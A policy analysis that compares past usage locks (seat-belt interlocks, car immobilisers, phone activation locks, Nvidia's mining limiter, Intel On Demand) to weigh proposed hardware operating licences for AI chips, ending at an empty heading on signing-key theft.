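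But the effect was fading by November, when only 41 percent of people in 1974 cars wore both belts, partly because drivers had learned to bypass the interlock. In telephone interviews with 2,226 drivers, 33 percent said someone had disabled theirs, usually by unplugging the seat sensor. Another 13 percent tricked it, for example by buckling the belt behind their backs. Among people who had owned their cars for up to six months, 30 percent had a disabled interlock, compared with 40 percent of those who had owned them for 15 to 18 months.

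The interlock also malfunctioned. Nine percent of drivers said their car had failed to start even though they had fastened the belt, and 2 percent said it had started when they had not.

Even a very low failure rate could have produced that many complaints. If a driver starts the car four times a day for a year (1,460 starts) and failures are independent, a failure rate of about 1 in 15,000 gives a 9 percent chance of at least one wrongful refusal. That rate is much lower than the 1 in 2,000 that FN had aimed for in its smart gun. The real failures were probably concentrated in faulty cars, so the average rate may have been higher. About half the drivers who reported a malfunction of any kind had not had it fixed.

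Some drivers disliked the interlock even when it worked properly, because they had to buckle up to warm the engine or move the car in the driveway. Overall, 59 percent of drivers had an unfavorable opinion of it, as did 41 percent of those who usually wore both belts, evidently because they objected to the lock more than to the belts.

### How Congress ended the requirement

By October 1973 NHTSA had received more than 400 letters about the interlock and estimated that over 98 percent were hostile. Constituents also sent Congress letters that Time's *A No to Belts and Bags* described as numerous and vehement. During the House debate, members told stories of drivers stranded by faulty interlocks and argued that the government had no business forcing people to buckle up. In August 1974 the House voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement, and in September the Senate backed a similar motion 64 to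 21.

The U.S. *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* became law on October 27, 1974. The law barred federal safety standards from requiring interlocks or accepting them as a way to comply, though carmakers could still fit them. It also limited warning buzzers to the eight seconds after the driver turned the key. Congress let garages remove interlocks and buzzers, although they could not remove other federally required safety equipment.

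The backlash also hurt efforts to require airbags. The same law gave Congress 60 days to veto any rule that required them. The Transportation Department accepted this as the best compromise it could get, according to the White House's *Enrolled Bill S. 355 Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* (1974), a file of advice to President Gerald Ford. IIHS concluded that the reaction to the interlock made airbag regulation harder for the next ten years.

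NHTSA had some warning before it issued the rule. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) found only one earlier study that the agency had funded. In that study, people renting cars wore belts on 56 percent of trips with an interlock, 49 to 51 percent with a light and buzzer, and 23 percent with neither. A third of the drivers in each group with a device said they would disconnect it in their own car. The interlock seemed to raise belt use only slightly more than the light and buzzer did, and people are less likely to tamper with a rental car than with their own.

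By 2002 seat-belt use had reached 75 percent, which the Transportation Research Board attributed largely to state laws that fined people for not wearing belts. Regulators eventually achieved much of what they wanted through fines rather than interlocks.

### Car keys with a secret code

An engine immobiliser cuts off the ignition, fuel supply or starter unless the driver has the right key. Down To Earth's *Not so easy* (1996) described a version from the German company Siemens:

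1. The engine's control unit sends a random number to a chip in the key.
2. The chip combines that number with a secret code to calculate a reply.
3. The control unit checks the reply against the answer it expects, and starts the engine if they match.

The random number changes each time, so a thief who records one exchange can't replay it to start the car. An immobiliser checks as often as the seat-belt interlock did, but the key responds without the driver having to do anything.

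The European Union decided in November 1995 that all new passenger cars must have an immobiliser from October 1998. Australia followed in 2001 and Canada in 2007. Immobilisers had been on sale since about 1990, mostly in expensive cars, and many carmakers were already changing their production lines in 1995 because they expected the European rule. The share of new Dutch cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20 percent in 1994 to 100 percent by 1998.

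In the United States, immobilisers spread much more slowly. By 2010 about a third of American cars had one, compared with almost 90 percent of Dutch cars (*The Engine Immobilizer*, 2013). Van Ours and Vollaard, who wrote the paper, thought many people took too few precautions because car theft was rare and easy to forget about. If so, even a lock that buyers don't mind may need a law to become universal.

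### How much theft did immobilisers prevent?

Simply comparing cars with and without immobilisers would be misleading, because the protected cars are usually newer and people who worry about theft buy more security. Van Ours and Vollaard avoided this problem by using the European rule as a natural experiment, since whether a car had an immobiliser depended mainly on its date of manufacture rather than on how worried its owner was.

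They collected Dutch records of cars and thefts from 1995 to 2008 for 24 models that were on sale both before and after immobilisers became standard. Their basic equation was

ln(theft rate) = β × (share of cars with an immobiliser) + effects of model, age, calendar year and year of manufacture

where β measures the effect of the immobiliser. They could separate it from the effect of the year of manufacture because different models got immobilisers in different years, between 1995 and 1998.

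In the final version of their study, *The engine immobiliser*, van Ours and Vollaard (2016) estimated that immobilisers reduced car theft by 40 percent, after allowing for thieves who switched to unprotected cars. The 2013 version had put the fall at about 50 percent, but it treated log changes as percentages, which exaggerates large falls. One of its main estimates, a log change of −0.46, is a fall of about 37 percent.

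The final version found that carmakers had to fit 34 cars, at €50 each, to prevent one theft. That makes the cost per prevented theft about €1,700. The 2013 version assumed that thieves stole 0.5 percent of cars a year before immobilisers and that a car lasted 14.5 years, which gives almost the same answer:

0.005 × 0.40 × 14.5 ≈ 0.029 thefts prevented per car, or one for every 34 cars

The study cited estimates of €5,000 to €12,000 for the social cost of a vehicle theft, so the immobiliser appears to be good value.

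The €50 cost of an immobiliser covers manufacturing but not false refusals. Start Rescue's *Faulty engine immobiliser*, a page from a British breakdown service, warns that a car won't run if the immobiliser doesn't receive the correct code, even when the driver has the right key. At €6,600 per theft, one of the study's middle estimates, the device saves about €190 per car, or €140 after subtracting the €50. If such a breakdown costs the owner €200, seven in ten cars would have to suffer one to cancel that benefit, which would require remarkably unreliable immobilisers.

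The protection varied by class of car. In the 2013 estimates, thefts of the two cheapest classes fell by about half, while thefts of executive cars fell by about 15 percent, a drop too small to distinguish from no effect. Some expensive cars already had immobilisers as optional extras, which may hide part of the benefit. But the result also fits what Dutch police told the researchers, that immobilisers mainly deterred joyriders and people who wanted a ride home. Professional thieves had better tools and more to gain. Smugglers of AI chips are likely to resemble the professionals, so the 40 percent figure may overstate what a chip lock could achieve.

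Thieves also adapted. Some took keys from homes, restaurants and car showrooms, and others hauled cars away on trucks. About ten years after immobilisers arrived, professional thieves learned to reprogram a car's electronics to start it without the original key. *Will an immobilizer save your car from being stolen?* (Ferapontov, 2020) reported on research showing that some modern immobilisers were still vulnerable. These methods took more skill or effort than hot-wiring, and the study found that cars with immobilisers stayed about equally well protected for their first ten years on the market.

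### Phones that stay locked after a thief erases them

A screen lock protects the information on a phone, but a thief may only want to erase the phone and sell it. Apple introduced Activation Lock in 2013 to make this harder. An erased iPhone has to contact Apple's servers during setup. If the servers have a record that the previous owner turned on the lock, setup requires that owner's account password. Without the password, a thief can sell the phone for parts but not as a working phone.

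The owner hardly ever notices this check because it happens at set-up, not in daily use. A server failure would delay people setting up phones but would not stop phones that already work. False refusals can still happen. For example, if the seller of a used phone forgot to turn off the lock, the buyer may be unable to use the phone until the seller helps.

Journalists and legislators called these locks "kill switches," although the phone's owner decides when to use them. Minnesota passed the first state law in May 2014, despite industry opposition (Henson, 2014, *Can 'Kill Switch' Laws Put An End To Smartphone Thefts?*). It required new smartphones from July 2015 to come with anti-theft software or be able to download it. Minnesota also barred shops from paying cash for used phones (Security Magazine, 2014, *Minnesota Enacts Nation's First Law Requiring Smartphone Kill Switch*), which made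 stolen phones harder to sell whether or not they had a lock.

California's law, signed that August, was stricter about getting people to use the lock. It required phones to prompt their owners to turn it on, according to *Kill Switch Bills and Laws Spread in 2014*, a summary by the recycling trade association ReMA. The lock also had to be reversible, so that owners who recovered their phones could use them again.

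Prompting owners to turn on the lock matters because a thief often can't tell whether a phone is locked until after stealing it. Suppose an unlocked phone sells for $300 and a locked one for $50 for parts. If 20 percent of owners use the lock, a stolen phone is worth $250 on average. If 90 percent do, it is worth $75. Widespread use of the lock therefore protects even owners who haven't turned it on.

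Apple and Samsung had locks before Minnesota or California acted, and carriers and manufacturers had pledged in 2014 to offer free anti-theft software by the following summer. The industry mainly complained that different rules in each state would stifle innovation, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Minnesota passes first-in-nation smart phone 'kill switch' law*. In the end, the major manufacturers applied California's requirements nationwide, according to FindLaw's *Smartphone Kill Switch Is Here and Already Reducing Theft*.

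### Did the phone locks reduce theft?

The early figures were encouraging. FindLaw's *iPhone Thefts Plummet After Apple's Kill Switch Introduced* compared the six months before and after Apple introduced the lock and reported that iPhone robberies fell by 38 percent in San Francisco and 24 percent in London. In New York, robberies involving Apple products were 19 percent lower in the first five months of 2014 than a year earlier. Thefts of Samsung phones, which did not get a similar lock until April, rose by 51 percent.

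If the cause had simply been a general fall in crime, Samsung thefts should have fallen too. The difference suggests that thieves reacted to Apple's lock, but also that some of them switched to stealing Samsung phones. If New York had started with 37 Samsung thefts for every 100 Apple robberies, the rise in Samsung thefts would have canceled out the fall in Apple robberies. Samsung phones may also have become more common, giving thieves more of them to steal. The San Francisco and London figures compare summer with winter, and the number of people out on the street with their phones differs between the two seasons.

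The national figures avoid the problem of switching between brands. PhoneArena's *As new kill-switch bill becomes law in California* reported that US smartphone thefts fell from 3.1 million in 2013 to 2.1 million in 2014, or 32 percent. But neither state's requirement for new phones took effect until July 2015, so the laws can't have caused this fall directly. At most, the prospect of legislation led manufacturers to add locks sooner. The evidence that phone locks reduced theft is suggestive but much weaker than the evidence for immobilisers, because none of these comparisons separated the effect of the locks from everything else that changed that year.

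### Which features mattered?

| | Seat-belt interlock | Engine immobiliser | Phone activation lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Driver, who often did not want the protection | Owner, at the thief's expense | Owner, at the thief's expense |
| When an honest user notices it | Whenever starting the car unbelted | Hardly ever | When setting up an erased phone |
| Cost of a false refusal | Stranded driver | Stranded driver | Phone that nobody can set up |
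| Adoption before the law | Small trials | About 20 percent of new Dutch cars in 1994 | Apple and Samsung phones |
| Outcome | Congress barred the requirement | Standard in new European cars | Major makers adopted it nationwide |

A false refusal by either the interlock or the immobiliser could leave a driver stranded, so the harm from a false refusal does not explain why the interlock failed and the immobiliser succeeded. How often false refusals happened might help explain it, but there is no comparable figure for immobilisers.

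The immobiliser also shows that a mandate does not always cause a backlash. Europe's rule covered every new car and the American interlock rule covered nearly every one, but Europe's required a device that already worked in many new cars. It also set a fixed date, unlike New Jersey's smart gun mandate.

Early adoption may partly reflect people's acceptance of a lock rather than cause it, since companies willingly sell locks that customers like or don't notice. Most carmakers had asked not to sell the interlock, and NHTSA should have taken that warning more seriously.

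Immobilisers and phone activation locks succeeded, and they differ most clearly from the seat-belt interlock in that owners wanted what they did and rarely had to think about them. With only three cases, it is hard to say which difference matters more. Some people who already wore seat belts disliked the interlock, which suggests that interruptions can turn people against a lock even when they agree with its purpose.

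A smart gun is closer to an immobiliser than to an interlock, but its owner could die if it wrongly failed to fire. An AI chip's operating licence could renew automatically, as unobtrusively as an immobiliser recognises a car key, but the chip's operator might try to disable the licensing mechanism, as drivers did with the seat-belt interlock in 1974. Only 2 percent of drivers said they wanted to disable the interlock but had held back because it was illegal. Data center companies have more to fear from the law, and one that depends on future chip shipments would probably be more cautious.

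## Usage limits on processors already sold by Nvidia and Intel

Nvidia and Intel have both sold processors with usage locks. Unlike car immobilisers and phone activation locks, which keep out thieves, these locks restrict the owner. In 2021 Nvidia began slowing cryptocurrency mining on its gaming graphics cards, and in 2023 Intel launched server processors with some functions switched off until the customer paid. Nvidia dropped its limit after about 20 months, by which time miners could already get around it on most cards. Intel appears to have abandoned its scheme in less than three years.

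### Why Nvidia slowed down its own cards

Until September 2022, people could earn the cryptocurrency Ethereum by mining, in which a computer makes enormous numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle. Graphics cards are good at this. A card's hash rate is the number of guesses it makes per second, usually given in millions (MH/s). In early 2021, miners were buying up cards during a general chip shortage, and gamers struggled to find any.

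In February 2021, Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 would mine Ethereum at about half its normal speed, so that more of the cards would go to gamers (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). Nvidia also introduced separate cards for miners. These had no display outputs, so miners could not later resell them to gamers and compete with Nvidia's new products.

The mining cards were not very attractive in themselves. The fastest would manage 86 MH/s at 320 watts, while the RTX 3080, a gaming card, managed 98 MH/s at 224 watts, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*. But a 3080 limited to half speed would manage only 49 MH/s. In May, as Wuebbling explained in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, Nvidia extended the limit to newly made 3080s and two other models, with a "Lite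 Hash Rate" label on the box, while cards already sold kept their full speed.

NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results* (2021) reports that limited cards made up over 80 percent of that generation's gaming shipments in the quarter ending August 1. The mining cards brought in $266 million, about 9 percent as much as Nvidia's gaming business. Some miners evidently bought the cards meant for them, but these figures don't show how many still bought gaming cards.

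### The driver Nvidia released by mistake

Nvidia put the limit in the card's driver, the software a computer uses to control the card. The driver checked for features of the Ethereum mining algorithm and for indirect signs of mining, such as a narrow connection to the rest of the computer or no monitor. To keep miners from substituting an altered driver, the card accepted only software with Nvidia's digital signature.

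In March 2021, less than a month after the RTX 3060 went on sale, Nvidia accidentally released a driver for software developers without the full mining limit. Notebookcheck reported that the card's mining speed rose from 25 MH/s to between 45 and 50 MH/s. The signature check worked as designed, because it verifies that a driver came from Nvidia, not that Nvidia meant to release it.

Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it. Smith (2021) pointed out in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the driver had no expiry date, so miners could use it indefinitely. The damage was limited because some of the other checks still worked and the driver ran only on Windows, while large mining companies preferred Linux.

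To fix the problem, Nvidia made RTX 3060s shipped from mid-May require a newer driver. In *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, Smith (2021) guessed that Nvidia had blown one or two tiny fuses in each new chip, a permanent change that would make the chip reject older firmware. The new requirement did not apply to cards sold in the previous 11 weeks. A company that issued operating licences for AI chips could make a similar mistake, though a licence issued in error would at least expire.

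### What the limit was worth to miners

Smith estimated that an RTX 3060 without the limit could earn a miner about $5 a day in profit. If the card used 120 watts and electricity cost 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power would cost about $0.35 a day, so the miner's revenue would be $5.35. At half speed and the same power use, the daily profit would be

0.5 × $5.35 − $0.35 ≈ $2.33

A miner who paid $400 for the card would recover the money in about 80 days at full speed and 170 days at half speed. The limit therefore made mining less profitable but didn't prevent it. Someone with 1,000 cards would gain about $2,700 a day by removing the limit, which could fund a lot of programming work to bypass it.

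Gamers had less reason to care about the limit, but few had a reason to defend it on a card they already owned. A gamer might want to mine overnight or sell the card to a miner later, and removing the limit would not make the card worse at running games. An immobiliser is different, because a car owner who disables it makes the car easier to steal. Nvidia's limit helped gamers as a group by leaving more cards in the shops, but it could only reduce a card's value to someone who had already bought it.

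One developer who defeated the mining limit could also help everyone else get around it. Third-party software restored about 70 percent of full mining speed in August 2021 and full speed on most of the limited cards by May 2022, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022).

On September 15, 2022, Ethereum switched to a system that did not need mining, so the limit no longer had a purpose. Nvidia removed it in a driver released the following month. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) tested an RTX 3080 Ti mining a related currency, Ethereum Classic, and measured 75 MH/s with the old driver and over 103 MH/s with the new one. The card was already running at 73 percent of full speed with the old driver, perhaps because the mining software was getting around part of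 the limit. Mining was unprofitable at either speed by then.

TechPowerUp (2022) judged that the limit had not helped gamers, and that card prices became more acceptable only after cryptocurrencies crashed and Ethereum mining ended. That seems broadly right, although the 2021 shortage might have been worse if every card had mined at full speed.

### Why it is hard to recognize a prohibited use

Unlike a chip, a computing task has no secret key that can prove its identity, so the lock has to infer the task's purpose from a series of instructions to move and multiply numbers. The person giving those instructions can change them.

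Ethereum mining was unusually easy to recognize because every miner had to calculate the same public function, or the network would reject their answer. But a rule that identified this function covered very little else. PC Gamer noted that miners could produce some other currencies at full speed.

AI training is much more varied. Developers change the design of their models, the precision of the numbers and the order of the calculations, often just to make training faster. A lock that detected one company's training program might miss another's, or miss the same company's program a year later. A broader rule would catch more training programs, but it would also catch more of the lawful work that uses similar arithmetic, such as weather simulation. Indirect signs, such as the lack of a monitor, have the same weakness, since many scientists also run graphics cards without one.

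Even a fairly accurate detector would cause many false refusals if prohibited work was rare. Suppose a data center runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are prohibited, and the detector catches 95 percent of the prohibited jobs and wrongly stops 1 percent of the others. It would stop 95 prohibited jobs and 99 lawful ones. For lawful jobs to make up only a tenth of all stopped jobs, the detector would have to wrongly stop only about 1 in 1,000 lawful jobs. Prohibited jobs would be even harder to detect if developers disguised them.

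A usage lock can work without identifying what the chips are computing. The proposal to restrict fast communication to a set number of AI chips, for example, would limit the size of any cluster. That should be harder to evade by rewriting a program than a lock that has to recognize the work, but it would also stop a lawful customer who needed a large cluster for something harmless.

### How Intel On Demand worked

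Intel avoided the recognition problem by locking specific circuits. Its 4th-generation Xeon server processors, launched in January 2023, contained accelerators, which are circuits that do one kind of job faster than the processor's general-purpose cores. Customers could unlock them on 36 of the 52 models, according to HPCwire's *Intel's Rental Service on Chips Could Face Buyer Backlash* (2023). TechSpot listed six functions the scheme covered.

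| Function | What it does |
|---|---|
| QuickAssist Technology | Speeds up encryption and compression |
| Dynamic Load Balancer | Spreads work across the processor's cores |
| Data Streaming Accelerator | Copies and moves data |
| In-Memory Analytics Accelerator | Speeds up database and analytics work |
| Software Guard Extensions | Protects data in memory from other software |
| Virtual RAID on CPU (5th generation only) | Manages groups of storage drives |

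Customers could pay once to unlock a function permanently or pay according to how much they used it. For someone with a Lenovo server, activation worked like this:

1. The customer ordered a function and received a code by email.
2. The customer entered the code and the processor's unique number on Lenovo's website, which generated an activation key for that processor.
3. The customer installed the key. Inside the processor, the hardware checked the permission, which Intel called a capability activation payload, against a key certificate stored in the processor's permanent memory.
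4. If the permission was genuine, the processor changed its settings, and the function became available after a full restart.

The Linux kernel documentation (2022) describes the certificate, the hardware check and two records that the processor could produce. One record listed the processor's current licences, and the other showed how much the customer had used each function, measured in seconds by default. Intel (2022) added an attestation service so that other equipment could verify both records.

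An operating licence for an AI chip would need several of the same parts, including a unique identity, a signed permission and a check inside the chip. But if activation failed on an On Demand processor, it lacked the extra feature and still worked as an ordinary processor, whereas an AI chip whose operating licence failed could stop working altogether.

### How customers and Linux developers reacted

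Intel argued that customers often didn't know when they bought a processor whether their software would ever use the accelerators, so they shouldn't have to pay for them in advance. This argument is reasonable if the locked processor is cheaper. Suppose the accelerators add $50 to the cost of each processor and one customer in ten wants them. Intel could charge everyone an extra $50 or charge that one customer $500. The other nine benefit from the second plan only if Intel takes the $50 off their price, and ServeTheHome objected that Intel was not selling the processors at a discount.

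Critics said customers were paying twice for the same chip. TechInsights' *It's On Demand and Nobody Asked for It* compared the scheme to BMW's charge for switching on heated seats already in the car. Intel had tried the idea in 2010, when it angered consumers by charging $50 to unlock features of a cheap Pentium processor.

Large server customers could buy from Intel's main rival, AMD, which did not charge to unlock features of its processors. They also had practical reasons to hesitate. Jim McGregor, an analyst quoted by HPCwire, thought companies would find it awkward to decide later that they needed an accelerator. Lenovo required every processor in a server to have the same On Demand functions, so customers could not unlock just one processor in a two-processor machine.

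Many servers run Linux, and Intel needed Linux developers to accept a driver for the scheme. In December 2021, the senior Linux maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman complained by email that the web page Intel had cited contained no code (Greg KH, 2021). Intel's engineer replied that the page held only documentation so far, but that he had included sample code with the driver. Kroah-Hartman asked whether the sample was "real" and what Intel was actually going to use. He was objecting to how Intel had submitted its work, not to paid locks. The developers merged the driver into Linux 5.18 in 2022 and added support for metered use in version 6.2, according to Phoronix's *Intel On Demand Driver Ready To Activate Your Licensed CPU Features*.

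Readers of the Linux news site LWN argued about the principle of charging a fee to unlock processor features. In *Thoughts on software-defined silicon*, littoral (2022) called the fee a "ransom" and hoped that competition from AMD would protect customers. Another reader, mr_bean (2022), thought paying to unlock an upgrade might be cheaper than buying a new processor and selling the old one.

### Does Intel still offer it?

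Intel seems to have stopped developing On Demand, though it made no formal announcement. It archived the project's public code repository on November 10, 2025, and removed most of the On Demand documents from its website. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* reported that the newer Xeon 6 processors did not have On Demand. An Intel notice (2026) gave September 26, 2025, as the last order date for some 4th-generation processors.

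Existing customers may still be able to use Intel On Demand. Lenovo's undated support page, *Enable Intel® On Demand Troubleshooting*, still explains what to do if an activation key doesn't work. But as of 2026 there is little sign that Intel wants to sell On Demand to new customers.

TechRadar's *Widely panned is an understatement* attributes the end of the scheme to customers who refused to pay for dormant circuits. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* says it is unclear whether On Demand ever took off. Without sales figures, it is hard to tell whether customers disliked the lock or had little interest in the accelerators. At the launch, an analyst told HPCwire that some of the work the accelerators were meant for did not exist yet. Either way, the activation system worked but did not create enough demand for Intel to continue the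 scheme.

### Locks that must withstand a state

Software developers serving miners defeated Nvidia's limit. A government that wanted to unlock smuggled AI chips could also employ laboratories to take the chips apart, try to steal the manufacturer's signing keys, or bribe an employee. If it had 10,000 chips worth $30,000 each, spending $30 million to defeat the lock would add only 10 percent to their cost. The added cost per chip would fall if the method also worked on later shipments.

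The defeat of Nvidia's limit is therefore good evidence that a similar lock would not stop a state, but it does not show that a much stronger one would fail. Nvidia relied heavily on a driver that customers installed themselves, and it was trying to make mining less profitable rather than impossible. Intel put its check in the processor's hardware, which is closer to what advocates of AI chip locks have in mind. However, a customer who broke the check would gain at most a function that Intel was willing to sell them, so On Demand is a poor test of how well such a lock would resist a determined attacker.

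Nvidia could also find out that its limit had failed, because NiceHash, whose software removed it, announced its success to attract miners. A state that defeated a lock on AI chips would have good reason to keep it secret, and the government relying on the lock might continue to trust it for years.

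## Operating licences built into AI chips

An operating licence would control a whole AI chip with the kind of signed permission that Intel On Demand used for single functions. Since January 2024, researchers have published several designs that work in broadly the same way and differ mainly in where the lock is and how hard it would be to break.

Operating licences built into AI chips stop a chip when its permission runs out, without anyone having to send a shutdown order. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) explains that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown building with no internet connection. The licence therefore has to work as a dead man's switch, like the handle that stops a train if the driver lets go.

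### From application to expiry

The easiest version to follow is "offline licensing," in which the chip can check a licence without being connected to anything. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, described a minimal design:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip an identity number that the owner can read but can't easily change. The chip also holds a secret key, which lets it prove to a regulator what firmware it is running.
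2. The owner sends the identity numbers to the regulator through a website or by email. The regulator might also ask who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for.
3. If the regulator approves, it signs a small file for each chip. The file contains the chip's identity number, a serial number for the licence and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work.
4. The owner loads the file. The chip checks that the identity number is its own, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key.
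5. The chip records the serial number, so that nobody can use the licence again, and starts counting down the allowance.
6. At zero, the chip looks for another licence in its memory. If there isn't one, it refuses to compute.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use up in about 7.7 days. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they track how long a chip has been in use. A regulator could instead meter energy, multiplications or data moved to memory.

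Some data centers keep sensitive machines off the internet. Their staff could bring in licences on a storage device. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) includes this option in its plan for a "pause button" on AI development. For most other operators, software could renew licences automatically.

### Where to put the lock

CNAS proposed putting a dedicated security module on every high-performance data center chip. The module would stop the chip from working if its firmware was invalid or out of date, or if it lacked a current operating licence where the rules required one. CNAS wanted to start with firmware on chips bound for countries with a high risk of diversion, then add packaging that would reveal tampering, and eventually make the hardware tamper-proof.

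RAND, a US research institute, published a working paper on the same idea in the same month, January 2024. It divided the mechanism into a licence, a meter and a throttle, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that RAND's version would cut a chip to 1 percent of its normal performance when the licence expired. At that speed, 100,000 smuggled chips would do the work of 1,000. An honest operator whose licence expired could still run some basic checks, but its data center would be unusable for most purposes.

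Petrie's 2025 design spreads the lock across the chip in thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block would control a function the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data. It would generate a random number, wait for the regulator to sign it, and stop working when its allowance ran out. Defeating one block would gain an attacker nothing, because the others would still spoil the calculation. The attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits.

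That redundancy also makes it more likely that a fault will block an honest user. Suppose a chip has 10,000 blocks, and a fault in any one of them can spoil its work. If faults are independent, keeping the chip's failure rate at 0.01 percent requires each block to wrongly refuse no more than one in 100 million renewals. Petrie acknowledges this risk and expects the testing that already works for other parts of a chip to control it.

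Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are the most ambitious of these designs. *flex HEGs memo* (2024), on AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's website, required that nobody be able to bypass the check without ruining the chip, and that officials be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes meeting these requirements with a sealed enclosure and a second processor that can read everything going in and out. If someone broke the seal, the device would wipe its secret keys and could also blow fuses that permanently disable the chip.

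An operating licence is only one of the rules a flexHEG could enforce. The second processor could limit the licence requirement to jobs above a certain size, or require a safety test during a large training run. To keep the rules current, it might require new firmware every three months and block the chip if the owner did not install it. The owner, a regulator or a group of governments could control the rules.

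| Design | What enforces the licence | Without a licence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Security module | Chip does not operate | Hardening the module against the chip's owner |
| RAND | Usage meter and throttle | Chip runs at 1 percent | Protecting counters that engineers designed for debugging |
| Petrie, 2024 | Firmware | Chip refuses to compute | Physical attacks and scarce secure memory |
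| Petrie, 2025 | Thousands of circuits | Chip's calculations go wrong | Redesigning the chip |
| FlexHEG | Second processor in a sealed enclosure | Depends on the rules | Cooling the enclosure and checking all the traffic |

### What firmware could do now, and what needs new chips

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) sorts possible changes to a chip into software, firmware, hardware added later and hardware designed in from the start. For licensing, the main distinction is between firmware and new circuits.

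A firmware lock needs a chip that rejects unsigned firmware, blocks a return to older versions, and has memory that the chip's owner can't rewrite. Nvidia's documentation suggests that its H100, a data center chip, has all three features. In 2024 Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six, with deployment possible within a year. The lock might be easier to build than Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining, because it would not need to tell one kind of computing from another. But these were rough guesses, made without access to the chips' internal designs.

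Memory may be a tighter constraint than programming time. To prevent a licence from being reused, the chip has to permanently change one bit of memory each time it accepts one, and Petrie thought an existing chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for this. With 100 bits and a five-year life, a chip could accept one licence every 18 days. Switching the chip off also erases the rest of its current licence, so each restart requires a new one, and 100 restarts would use up all the bits. Petrie's alternative is for the chip to request fresh approval every time it starts, which saves memory but means the chip can't start until the regulator replies.

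The firmware update also has to reach the chips that matter. Petrie suggested making the update a legal duty, or a condition of the warranty or of buying more chips. A large cloud company would probably comply, but a smuggler who already had the chips could keep the old firmware and give up the warranty.

A lock that can withstand attacks by an owner with a laboratory needs new hardware. CNAS estimated that leading chip firms could harden their chips in 18 months to 4 years, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* allows another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use. By those estimates, a program that began at the end of 2026 would produce its first hardened chips between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and they would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

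The silicon should be cheap. Petrie puts each security block at under 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. The larger burdens are likely to be engineers' time, the signing service and lost performance. In a flexHEG, all the chip's traffic passes through the second processor, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that nobody had worked out how much this would slow the chip down. O'Gara and colleagues add that a sealed enclosure could make it harder to cool chips that already run very hot.

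The newest papers still describe designs, not products. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classed off-switches and hardware-enforced licences as technically plausible but without a working prototype. It judged licences that build on chips' existing security features more promising, provided they don't have to resist a state. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which favors hardware controls over restrictions on publishing AI models, treats flexHEGs as one layer of protection that still depends on solving significant problems. In August 2026, *Resourced Authority* modelled how a scheme for governing AI agents that includes offline licences might work.

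### When 100,000 chips renew

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips that renew their licences every day, and each renewal has a 0.01 percent chance of failing for reasons peculiar to that chip, such as a corrupted file. The expected number of chips that stop is

100,000 × 0.0001 = 10

A data center can replace ten chips from its spares, though a training run using them might have to pause. On more than 99 percent of days, it would have 20 or fewer to replace.

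Now suppose the regulator's signing service breaks down. The chips keep working for a grace period while they try to renew their licences. If the service is still down when that period ends, all 100,000 chips stop. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, each further day would cost the company $4.8 million. Every other company that relied on the service would also lose the use of its chips.

The grace period also removes most of the small failures. If a chip can try again, and the second attempt fails independently of the first, the chance that both fail is

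0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001

One of the company's chips would then stop about once every 1,000 days. Trying again does nothing about a signing service that stays down.

If there is a 1 percent chance each year of an outage longer than the grace period, outages will stop an average of 1,000 chips a year, while isolated failures will stop fewer than one. Making each chip's renewal ten times more reliable would therefore prevent less than one stoppage a year on average, while halving the risk of a long outage would prevent 500. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise a 99.99 percent renewal success rate even if its customers were still exposed to long outages, which are the greater risk.

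The signing service could be a large operation. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 security blocks each and two licences per block per day. That comes to two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second.

Operators could limit the damage by staggering their renewals. If 30-day licences expired evenly through the month, each day of an outage beyond the grace period would stop only about 3,300 of the 100,000 chips. But staggering won't help after a power cut, because in Petrie's 2025 design every block's allowance resets to zero when the chip loses power. The whole data center would need new licences at once, perhaps during the same emergency that cut off its internet connection. Petrie suggests satellite links or couriers as a backup.

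Longer licences also help with outages, but with a 30-day licence and a one-week grace period, a diverted chip could run for up to 37 days, and 22 on average, after the regulator stopped renewing its licence. An owner who had saved up unused licences could run it for longer. Petrie proposes that the chip prove it has used its old licences before the regulator issues more.

### If someone steals the signing key

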